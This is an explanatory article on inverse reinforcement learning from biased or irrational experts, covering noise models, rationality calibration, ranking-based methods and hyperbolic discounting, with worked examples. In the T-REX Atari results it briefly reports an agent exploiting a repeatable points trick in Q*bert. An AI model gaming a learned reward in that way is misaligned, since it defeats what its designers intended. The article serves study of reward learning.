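# Inverse reinforcement learning from irrational or biased experts

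## Inferring what someone wants from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person or other agent wants from a record of their behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a rule for scoring outcomes and a program learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). By then, economists had been studying a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, for more than a decade.

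Records of people's behaviour are often easier to get than statements of what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both literatures, describes a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

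The observed agent is called the "expert", even if they are not skilled. In a study of someone's eating, for example, that person is the expert even if they fail to keep to their diet every week. Most IRL methods assume that the expert acts well apart from random mistakes, but people depart from good choices in systematic ways.

### Running a planner forwards and backwards

A street has five squares in a row, with a tea shop on square 1 and a bookshop on square 5. Nora starts on square 2. Her *state* is the square she stands on, and her *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Here every step succeeds, but on an icy street a step might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave her where she was.

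A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action to represent what Nora wants. In this example, entering the tea shop brings 4, entering the bookshop brings 10, and every other step brings 0. The walk ends at either shop. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.8, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4.

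A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward Nora can expect from that state if she follows the policy. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. On square 2, Q is 4 for a step left, which ends the walk with tea, and 6.4 for a step right, which puts her on the way to the bookshop, so a perfect Nora steps right.

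The *planner* is the function that turns a reward function into a policy. It includes everything about how Nora turns what she wants into what she does, including her patience. If her discount factor is lowered to 0.6, the bookshop is worth only 3.6 from square 2, so she turns left even though her tastes haven't changed.

IRL runs the planner backwards. An analyst sees Nora turn right and looks for reward functions that would have made the planner produce that step. If the analyst assumes perfect planning and a discount factor of 0.8, Nora must value the bookshop at least 1.6 times as much as the tea shop. With a discount factor of 0.6, the same step implies that she values it at least 2.8 times as much. So the answer depends on the planner that the analyst assumes as well as on the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*,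 write this as f(R) = g(R\*), where f is the planner the analyst assumes, g the planner the expert really uses, R the reward function the analyst infers and R\* the true one. If f and g differ, the analyst's model is misspecified, and R need not resemble R\*.

### Noisy rationality and Bayes' rule

Nobody behaves perfectly, and a method that assumed perfection would break at the first odd step. The usual repair is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

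P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

To get probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for each available action and divides by the total. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. On square 2, Nora is equally likely to go either way at β = 0, turns right 92 per cent of the time at β = 1, and almost always turns right at β = 5. The formula also makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. On square 4, where turning back would waste more, she goes on to the bookshop 97 per cent of the time at β = 1.

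The source of the randomness is open to interpretation. Machine learning researchers tend to treat it as error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead treat each choice as optimal, given passing private reasons that the analyst cannot see. If those reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the result is the same formula. Under both interpretations, the expert knows every Q exactly, and the noise enters only at the moment of choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises the model as an account of human limits for this reason, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need a perfect estimate of the value of every action.

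With a probability for each action in hand, the analyst can apply Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior P(R), which says how plausible each reward function is before any observation, and update it on the observed pairs of states and actions:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities for Nora. The bookshop is worth 10 to her in the first and 5 in the second, and the tea shop is worth 4 in both. With β = 1, she turns right on square 2 with probability 0.92 in the first and 0.31 in the second. If the two started out equally plausible, one right turn raises the probability of the first to 75 per cent, and right turns on three separate walks raise it to 96 per cent.

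Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and that the expert's policy stays the same throughout. A newcomer still learning the street would violate the second assumption. The calculation also requires a separate run of the planner for each candidate reward function, so for anything larger than a toy problem, Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior (the updated distribution) and reuse the last plan wherever it still holds.

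### Random slips and systematic bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Take a slightly milder case, 9 days out of 10, so that the sums stay finite. Each day offers two actions, and dividing the noisy rationality formula for one by the formula for the other gives

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β[Q(smoke) − Q(abstain)])

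The left-hand side is 9. Taking logarithms with β = 1 gives smoking a value ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than abstaining. Q includes future consequences, so this difference already accounts for any harm the smoker expects to suffer later. We would therefore infer that the person prefers to smoke, all things considered.

More data makes the problem worse, because it narrows the interval around an estimate with the wrong sign. The rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 4.3 after ten days, from 1.5 to 2.9 after a hundred days at the same rate, and from 2.0 to 2.4 after a thousand. Changing β does not help either, because any positive β rescales the 2.2 without changing its sign.

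Suppose the person values abstaining at 1 more than smoking. Noisy rationality with β = 1 then predicts smoking on 27 per cent of days. Lowering β adds noise and raises the prediction towards 50 per cent, but never above it. Noise alone therefore cannot explain why someone who prefers to abstain smokes on 90 per cent of days. That takes a systematic bias, a departure from the best action that recurs in the same direction and so does not average out. The formula works well enough in the opposite case, a former smoker who lapses one day in ten. It gives abstaining a value 2.2 higher than smoking, which is the right direction.

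Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, simulated a similar case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the analyst wants to infer how much she values having it done. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random noise of unknown size assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 to her. When she does the work on day nine, the estimate returns to about where it stood before any observation, because the model can now explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. People who care a great deal about a task often put it off like this, yet the model's estimate is confidently wrong on day six and almost uninformative by the end.

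Noisy rationality is still the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions when training AI systems on people's stated preferences between outputs, and points out that it treats departures from reward as uniform random noise rather than bias.

Someone may reply that the smoker simply likes smoking and that talk of quitting is weak evidence of wanting to quit. The tally of days doesn't refute this. Choosing a different noise model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a different planner paired with a different reward function can produce the same behaviour.

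### Predicting people and learning what they value

How much the smoker's false reward function matters depends on what the analyst uses it for. It correctly gives a 90 per cent chance of smoking tomorrow, so it is good enough for an analyst who only wants to predict or imitate the expert. That analyst may not need a reward function at all, because imitation learning fits a policy directly to the observed actions. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), imitation learning works when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones.

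Predictions can go wrong when the situation changes. If the smoker is offered a scheme that locks the cigarettes away for a month, the inferred reward function predicts a refusal, but a person who wants to quit may well sign up. Changed situations are also a main reason for inferring rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function carries over. Economists rely on the same property. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars. The study estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax to predict the effects of a lower one, because past tax rates had varied too little to show those effects directly.

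A false reward function is inadequate for learning what the person values, even if nothing changes. An assistant that treated the 2.2 as what the smoker values would keep supplying cigarettes. Predictive accuracy is a poor safeguard against this error, as another example from Steinhardt and Evans shows. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the goal right but makes small errors about how the work leads to it can easily be less accurate, so a method that selects for accuracy would pick the wrong account of what the person wants.

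In the same series of essays on learning human values, Christiano argues more generally that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better than the expert by the expert's own standards, a system has to distinguish the expert's mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, and only the model of error contains that information. Christiano doubts that writing such a model is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks a simple error model is accurate enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but not for tasks like designing a city.

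### What even a perfect expert leaves open

Some ambiguity is unrelated to bias and mostly harmless. Multiplying all of Nora's rewards by ten leaves her best route unchanged. If the expert is noisy and β is unknown, the scale is ambiguous too, because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the rewards. A less obvious ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for the states that end the walk, and replaces R(s,a,s′), the reward for going from s to s′ by action a, with R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 5 on square 4 and 0 elsewhere, Nora gains 4 on entering that square and loses 5 on leaving it. Discounted back to square 2, the gain and the loss are both 3.2, so they cancel. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove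 that even unlimited data from a noisily rational expert with known β cannot rule out shaping, or reshuffles of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keep its average the same. None of these changes affects which policy is best in the environment where the analyst watched the expert. The reshuffles can do harm if the dynamics change, because rewards that average out correctly under the old probabilities may not do so under the new ones.

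### Four ways to treat the expert's bias

An analyst studying a biased expert can ignore the bias, treat every departure from the best action as noise, and accept the resulting error. If psychologists already have a formula for the bias, the analyst can build it into the model of how the expert plans, as Evans and colleagues do for false beliefs and for time inconsistency (making plans and later abandoning them). If the expert plans sensibly but is mistaken about what actions lead to, the analyst can estimate those mistaken beliefs, most easily on a task whose reward is undisputed, such as winning a game of tennis. The analyst can also assume no particular bias and learn the expert's whole way of planning from data.

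## Treating every mistake as random noise

An analyst who leaves the bias out of the model keeps the default noisy rationality formula and only has to choose β. Many researchers just use a default value for β. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, sets the equivalent parameter to 1 "for simplicity".

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Much of the appeal is convenience. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a single formula covers most of the ways in which people reveal what they want. A person picks an option c from a set C, and each option stands for a course of behaviour ψ(c) with a total reward R(ψ(c)):

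P(c | R, C) ∝ exp(βR(ψ(c)))

The analyst only has to specify C, the set of options the person had, and what behaviour each option stands for. For example, a robot might be crossing a room with a rug in it. If the person compares two routes, C contains those two routes. If the person demonstrates a route, C contains every possible route. If the person pushes the robot aside, C contains every possible push, and each push stands for the planned route bent smoothly through the point the robot is pushed to. With an off switch, the person can either let the robot carry on or make it stand still from then on. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that the rest of the planned route was worse than standing still.

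An analyst can multiply these probabilities together, with a separate β for each kind of evidence, and apply Bayes' rule to the product. Comparisons need especially little computation because the denominator has only two terms. For demonstrations, the denominator sums over every possible route, so researchers approximate it.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula. Suppose the analyst knows only that the expert settles for "good enough", falling short of the best reward by some average amount. The formula is then the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond that fact, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about how the expert errs, but a poor one when the expert is known to err in one direction.

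The assumed set of options can also be wrong, since nobody observes which routes the demonstrator considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### What β changes

Tuning β rescales the smoker's inferred preference for smoking, which is (1/β) ln 9, but cannot reverse it. β also controls how far a single observation shifts the analyst's beliefs. In the earlier example, Nora starts between a tea shop worth 4 to her and a bookshop worth either 10 or 5. Suppose the bookshop is worth 10, so turning right is correct and turning left is a mistake.

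| Assumed β | Odds for the true reward function after one right turn | Odds for the false one after one slip to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 5 | 56 to 1 | 160,000 to 1 |

Setting β too high is riskier than setting it too low, which only loses information, because a single mistake can then lead to near-certainty about the wrong answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version of this risk. If a choice's true reward is Δ below that of the best option, its probability in the model under the true reward function is at most exp(−βΔ). Their simulations showed the same asymmetry, and they advise analysts who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side.

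### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

Steering a robot through a task is usually harder than saying which of two recordings looks better, so a low β may fit a person's demonstrations while a high β fits their comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues estimate each β in a calibration phase. They give the person a known reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and pick the β that makes the feedback most probable.

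Their simulated experts moved around small grids whose coloured squares carried different rewards. The analyst fitted β on four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown one from five more. The measure was regret, the value lost by following the best policy for the inferred reward function instead of the best policy for the true one. When the expert was noisily rational, the fitted β did about as well as the true β, and much better than β = 1 if the feedback was very noisy.

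Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated experts systematic biases. Fitting β lowered regret for myopic experts, who discount the future too heavily, and for experts who attend mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For all three biases, knowing the exact bias often worked far better than only fitting β.

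They also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β on four of the reward functions improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a realistic β let it avoid relying on the error-prone demonstrations. The sample was small, and the errors came mainly from the awkward interface, so they were close to the kind that the noise model describes.

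Calibration also needs a task whose reward function the analyst already knows. It is hard to see what that task would be for the smoker. Someone who navigates a coloured grid well may still smoke every day against their own wishes, so a β estimated from the grid task would not apply to their smoking.

### Fitting β to the person

People differ in care and skill, so another option is to give each person their own β. If the analyst knows those values, mistakes can show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfectly rational teacher who prefers restaurant A to restaurant B will always choose A, however small the difference in reward. If a teacher with β = 1 chooses A 73 per cent of the time, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

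Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4. At each step, their program queried the teacher whose answer was expected to be most informative, and it learned faster than a program that always queried the most rational teacher. It queried high-β teachers first, to determine which restaurants were better, and lower-β teachers later, to determine by how much. The method requires knowing each β beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't capture systematic biases.

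Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and each crowdworker's β together, so they don't need to know β in advance. They use only comparisons, without any test questions. Their program alternates between assigning a higher β to workers whose choices agree with the current reward estimates and re-estimating the rewards with more weight on those workers. In their experiments, this worked well even when many workers clicked at random or answered maliciously.

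They let β range from −1 to 1, where −1 describes a worker who reverses their answers. Only a negative β could correct the sign of the smoker's inferred preference. At β = −1, smoking on nine days out of ten implies that abstaining is better by 2.2. But the formula contains only the product of β and the reward difference, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. With a crowd, the analyst can choose the sign by assuming that most workers are honest, but that assumption doesn't help with a single smoker. It also fails if most workers share a bias, because the accurate minority then looks unreliable or even malicious.

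*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) has a similar limit. It gives each demonstrator a β and a personal error in perceiving the reward, so demonstrator i acts on R + εᵢ instead of R. This covers more than noise, since εᵢ can push someone in the same direction every time. However, behaviour depends only on the sum, so adding some amount to R and subtracting it from every εᵢ changes nothing observable. The method can average out biases that differ between people, but if all the demonstrators make the same error, there is no way to tell from the data whether it belongs in R.

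### Fitting β to the response

A person's reliability also varies from one question to the next, but many models keep each annotator's β constant across contexts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training AI systems on people's preferences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with context and estimates it together with the reward, which can give confusing questions less weight. But if the same β applies whichever response the annotator picks, the smoker's problem remains within each question. When three out of four annotators fall for a biased answer, the model rates that answer (1/β) ln 3 higher than the other.

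*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes β depend on the response that the annotator chose. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula for β is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. This can reverse the sign. If three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the accurate answer, the accurate one ends up with the higher reward whenever its β is more than three times that of the biased choices.

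The researchers tested this on a set of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first number one hears. They paired accurate answers with biased ones and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on these preferences. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the accurate answer.

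| Training | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Simulated preferences, fixed or random β | about 1.7% |
| Simulated preferences, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The formula predicts the poor result for fixed β, since those models learned faithfully from labels that were mostly wrong. The improvement over fixed β depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. The share of accurate answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent.

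So the correction comes from the judge's knowledge of particular biases, even though the analyst never writes down a formula for any of them. The test questions had agreed right answers and the biased labels were simulated, so they were an easier case than real disputes about what someone wants. A judge that flagged each cigarette as a mistake could make abstaining rank above smoking for the smoker, if abstaining got more than nine times the β of smoking. But the judge would then have decided what the smoker really wants. The researchers acknowledge the danger of paternalism and defend the method by arguing that it corrects only for biases that psychologists have long studied.

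### Learning from rankings of poor demonstrations

Instead of adjusting β, the analyst can stop assuming that the demonstrations are any good. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, need only a ranking of them from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. The probability that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i is

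P(j above i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

where R(i) and R(j) are the predicted totals. This is the noisy rationality formula again with β = 1, but it now describes the ranking and not the behaviour. To get more training data out of a few demonstrations, Brown and colleagues compare short clips from them. A second program then learns by trial and error to maximise the inferred reward.

This could work for the smoker. Suppose they keep a diary for ten weeks and rank the weeks from worst to best. If they rank the weeks with fewer cigarettes higher, the inferred reward function will favour abstaining, even if they smoked on most days of every week.

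Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained programs and ranking the demonstrations by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346, compared with 800, but the inferred reward tracked the true score poorly and the program had found a repeatable trick for earning points. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

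The ranking does not have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they ordered between 63 and 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. If the demonstrator improves with practice, the order of the attempts can replace the ranking. *TROFI* (2025), a later method built on T-REX, needs only some of the recorded behaviour to be ranked.

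Rankings help when people judge better than they act. A golfer with a bad swing can still tell a good round from a bad one. If the same bias affects both the behaviour and the ranking, T-REX will learn that bias as part of the reward.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

The methods so far return a single best guess or a probability for each candidate. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead return the whole set of reward functions that are consistent with the expert's behaviour. The analyst declares a bound ε on how far the expert falls short, and a reward function R stays in the set if

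(best possible value under R) − (expert's value under R) ≤ ε

To give ε a fixed meaning, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. For the smoker, let d be the reward for abstaining minus the reward for smoking, so that d lies between −1 and 1. If d is positive, the smoker loses an average of 0.9d per day compared with always abstaining. If d is negative, the average loss is 0.1|d| per day compared with always smoking. A bound of 0.05 therefore allows any d from −0.5 to about 0.06, and a bound of 0.45 allows any d from −1 to 0.5.

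Both ranges include positive and negative values, so this method does not lead to the false conclusion that the smoker prefers to smoke. It leaves the question open, which is right given so little information. But the result is reliable only if the bound is correct. If the true d is 0.5 and the analyst assumes a bound of 0.05, the set excludes the truth.

More demonstrators can narrow the set, because a reward function has to satisfy every demonstrator's bound. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that adding imperfect experts to one optimal expert can shrink the set considerably. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal expert is unnecessary if the imperfect ones together reveal enough about the task.

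They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and acted as if the others did not exist. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best policy, measured under the inferred reward function, fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard noisy rationality method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, and a method that treats frequent behaviour as desirable will take this as evidence against using it. The bounds let each demonstrator miss most of the portals without treating this as evidence against those portals. However, if nobody had known about a portal, no demonstration would have shown its benefits.

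To get a single reward function from the set, Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy, so the analyst must supply that policy as well as the bounds. If the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This works only if the analyst has an independent way to recognise good performance.

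### When noise is a reasonable assumption

When an expert repeatedly faces the same choice between two options, the noise model correctly infers which option is better if the expert picks it more than half the time. This is plausible for a driver who sometimes misses a turn. With many experts, it also helps if they make different mistakes, so that their errors don't reinforce each other. A rough estimate of β is enough for many purposes if it errs on the low side. A more exact estimate requires a calibration task that resembles the real task.

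One sign that the model is failing is a fitted β that differs substantially between calibration tasks. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, β was stable across reward functions for myopic experts but varied much more for optimistic ones, for whom fitting it had not helped. Another sign is that no reward function closely reproduces the behaviour, as happened with extreme optimism and extreme pessimism.

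A model can fit behaviour closely without identifying the expert's reward function. When the simulated experts were so myopic that they cared about almost nothing beyond the next step, the fitted β was stable and the model reproduced their behaviour well. But almost every reward function fitted equally well, so the analyst had learned very little about what the experts wanted. The mistake is even harder to detect in the smoker's case, because the false reward function reproduces the record exactly. The analyst would need other evidence, such as how the smoker ranks past weeks or whether they accept an offer to lock the cigarettes away.

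## Building in a known bias: time inconsistency and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built two known biases into the planner, time inconsistency and ignorance of the state of the world, and then inferred rewards in the usual way. An ignorant expert might, for example, walk to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed. Their model does not cover false beliefs about what actions do, or experts who plan only a few steps ahead.

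### Hyperbolic discounting

With an exponential discount factor, such as Nora's 0.8, each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. If she would wait one more day for a larger reward next month, she would also wait one more day for it today. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a reward at delay d by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steep the discounting is. The curve falls quickly over the first few steps and then flattens. In a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues give an example that works with k = 1. Today, $80 on day 8 is worth 80/9 ≈ 8.9 and $70 on day 7 is worth 70/8 ≈ 8.8, so the person plans to wait for the $80. On day 7 the $70 is worth its full 70, while the $80 is still a day off and worth only 40. The person takes the $70.

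Every kind of discounting except exponential can produce such reversals, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

The same formula can explain the smoker. Suppose a cigarette gives 3 units of pleasure immediately and 5 units of harm the next day. With k = 1, smoking today is worth 3 − 5/2 = 0.5, and smoking tomorrow is worth 3/2 − 5/3 ≈ −0.2. The smoker therefore smokes today and intends to stop tomorrow, but the next day the same calculation applies. With a rationality parameter β of 4.4, this person smokes on 90 per cent of days. Noise alone could not produce that rate, because each cigarette does more harm than good.

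### Naive and sophisticated experts

How someone plans depends on both their discount curve and what they expect to do later. Evans and colleagues distinguish a *naive* expert, who assumes that their future self will rank the options as they do now, from a *sophisticated* expert, who correctly predicts their own changes of mind.

Their example has two people, Alice and Beth, looking for lunch. In a simplified version, a donut shop is 3 steps from the start and a vegetarian cafe is 2 steps beyond it. A detour avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe in 7 steps. Both women have k = 1 and value the donut at 10 and the cafe at 24.

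Alice is naive. From the start, the donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5, the cafe by the main road is worth 24/6 = 4.0, and the cafe by the detour is worth 24/8 = 3.0, so she sets out for the cafe along the main road. One step before the donut shop, she still plans to walk past it, since the cafe is worth 6 and the donut 5. At the door, the donut is worth 10 and the cafe 24/3 = 8, so she goes in.

Beth is sophisticated. She knows that she too would stop at the donut shop, so she expects the main road to lead to a donut worth 2.5. She takes the detour because it is worth 3.0.

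To turn this into a planner, Evans and colleagues add the delay d to the noisy rationality formula:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

EU is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s, d steps in the future. The first term is the reward for that action, discounted for the delay. The second term is the average value of what follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the expert expects to take there. The recursion stops when the walk ends.

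The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive expert draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), so it assumes its future self will evaluate the options with delays measured from the present. The sophisticated expert draws it from P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how its future self will actually choose on reaching s′. For both types, d is 0 when they take a real action.

At the start, Alice and Beth each imagine standing at the donut shop. Alice uses the delays measured from the start, 3 for the donut and 5 for the cafe, so she compares 2.5 with 4.0 and predicts that she will walk on. Beth uses the delays she will face at the shop, 0 and 2, so she compares 10 with 8 and predicts that she will go in. But Beth values that donut at only 2.5 in her plan, because it is still 3 steps away when she makes the plan.

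### What each path implies about the cafe

An analyst who sees only the path can infer the value of the cafe from it. In the table, the donut is worth 10 and there is no noise. The time-consistent expert has a discount factor of 0.8, and the other two have k = 1.

| Observed path | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, stops for the donut | below 15.6 | below 30 | below 20 |
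| Main road, walks past to the cafe | above 15.6 | above 30 | above 30 |
| Detour to the cafe | never | never | 20 to 30 |

If Alice stops for a donut, an analyst who assumes consistency wrongly concludes that the cafe is worth less than 15.6 to her. An analyst who knows that she is naive concludes only that it is worth less than 30. This is correct but leaves open whether she wanted a donut from the start.

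Evans and colleagues remove some of this vagueness by placing an identical donut shop closer to the starting point. Suppose it is 2 steps away in the opposite direction. A donut there is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3 at the start, so Alice heads for the cafe only if the cafe is worth more than 20. If she then stops at the farther donut shop, the cafe must be worth between 20 and 30. A time-consistent expert who knew the map would never walk to the farther of two identical shops, so an analyst who assumes consistency has to call her path a mistake.

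Even without the second shop, Beth's detour implies that she values the cafe at between 20 and 30. The longer walk would not be worth it if she valued the cafe at less than 20, and if she valued it at more than 30, she could trust herself to pass the donut shop and would take the main road.

These ranges depend on k. If k is unknown, the detour implies that the agent prefers the donut to the cafe when it is at the door, or 10 > C/(1 + 2k), where C is the value of the cafe. A stronger preference for the cafe can therefore produce the same walk if discounting is steeper. A cafe worth 24 requires k above 0.7, and a cafe worth 40 requires k above 1.5.

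The ranges also depend on the expert being one of these three types. Skalse and Abate describe a fourth, the *resolute* expert, who discounts hyperbolically but sticks to the initial plan. With k = 1, a resolute expert would walk past the donut shop to reach any cafe worth more than 15.

### Experts who do not know the state of the world

The model so far assumes that the expert knows which restaurants are open. To relax this, Evans and colleagues give the expert a probability p(s) for each possible state of the world, which changes with each observation o by Bayes' rule:

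p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

Suppose a noodle shop stands on the detour, 4 steps from the start, and has closed for the day. Carl thinks it is open with probability 0.9. On the way he sees that its windows are dark, which he would expect with probability 0.9 if the shop were closed and 0.1 if it were open. The weights for open and closed are now equal, at 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, so his belief that it is open falls to 0.5. A "closed" sign on the door lowers it to 0, and he carries on to the cafe.

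Carl has now walked the same path as Beth. If he values noodles at 30, with the cafe at 24 and k = 1 as before, the detour was worth 0.9 × 30/5 + 0.1 × 24/8 = 5.7 to him at the start, well above the 4.0 that a naive expert expects from the main road. He didn't need to foresee temptation to choose the detour. If he had believed the noodle shop had only a 0.1 chance of being open, the detour would have been worth 3.3 and he would have taken the main road.

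So the analyst cannot tell from the path alone how much Carl likes noodles. If he expected the shop to be open, the detour suggests that he likes them a lot. If he knew it was closed, his liking for noodles had no effect on the walk. The analyst has to infer Carl's beliefs and rewards together.

False beliefs explain much of the behaviour that looks irrational, but some smokers are hard to explain this way. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, describes a smoker who knows the health effects, has tried to quit several times, and has learned from experience what the cravings are like. It is hard to identify a false belief that would explain why he smokes.

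### Inferring rewards, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues describe a possible expert by five things: the reward function, the initial beliefs, the type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount parameter k, and the noise parameter, which is β in the notation used here. They then apply Bayes' rule to the whole package:

P(expert | actions) ∝ P(actions | expert) × P(expert)

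The candidates include a time-consistent expert, so the method does not assume that the expert is biased. If consistent planning explains the behaviour well, the method gives that candidate a higher probability.

To compute the result, they divide each continuous quantity into a grid of values, run the planner for every combination, and multiply the probabilities of the observed actions. For a small example with six candidates, suppose the analyst sees someone take the detour in a world without the noodle shop or the second donut shop. The donut is worth 10, β is 5, and noise affects only the choices at the start and at the donut shop. The table gives the probability of the detour for each candidate.

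| Type of expert | Cafe worth 12 | Cafe worth 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Naive | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Sophisticated | 0.7% | 92% |

If all six candidates were equally plausible beforehand, the sophisticated expert with a cafe worth 24 now has a probability of 98 per cent, so one walk has revealed both the bias and the preference. But the result depends heavily on the assumed noise. With β = 1, the same candidate's probability is only 36 per cent, because a noisy expert of any type might take the detour by chance.

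Evans and colleagues wrote their planner in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. The analyst writes a short program that simulates an expert making choices, and WebPPL computes which settings of the program best explain the observed choices. The analyst can add a new bias by changing a few lines of the simulation, without changing the inference procedure.

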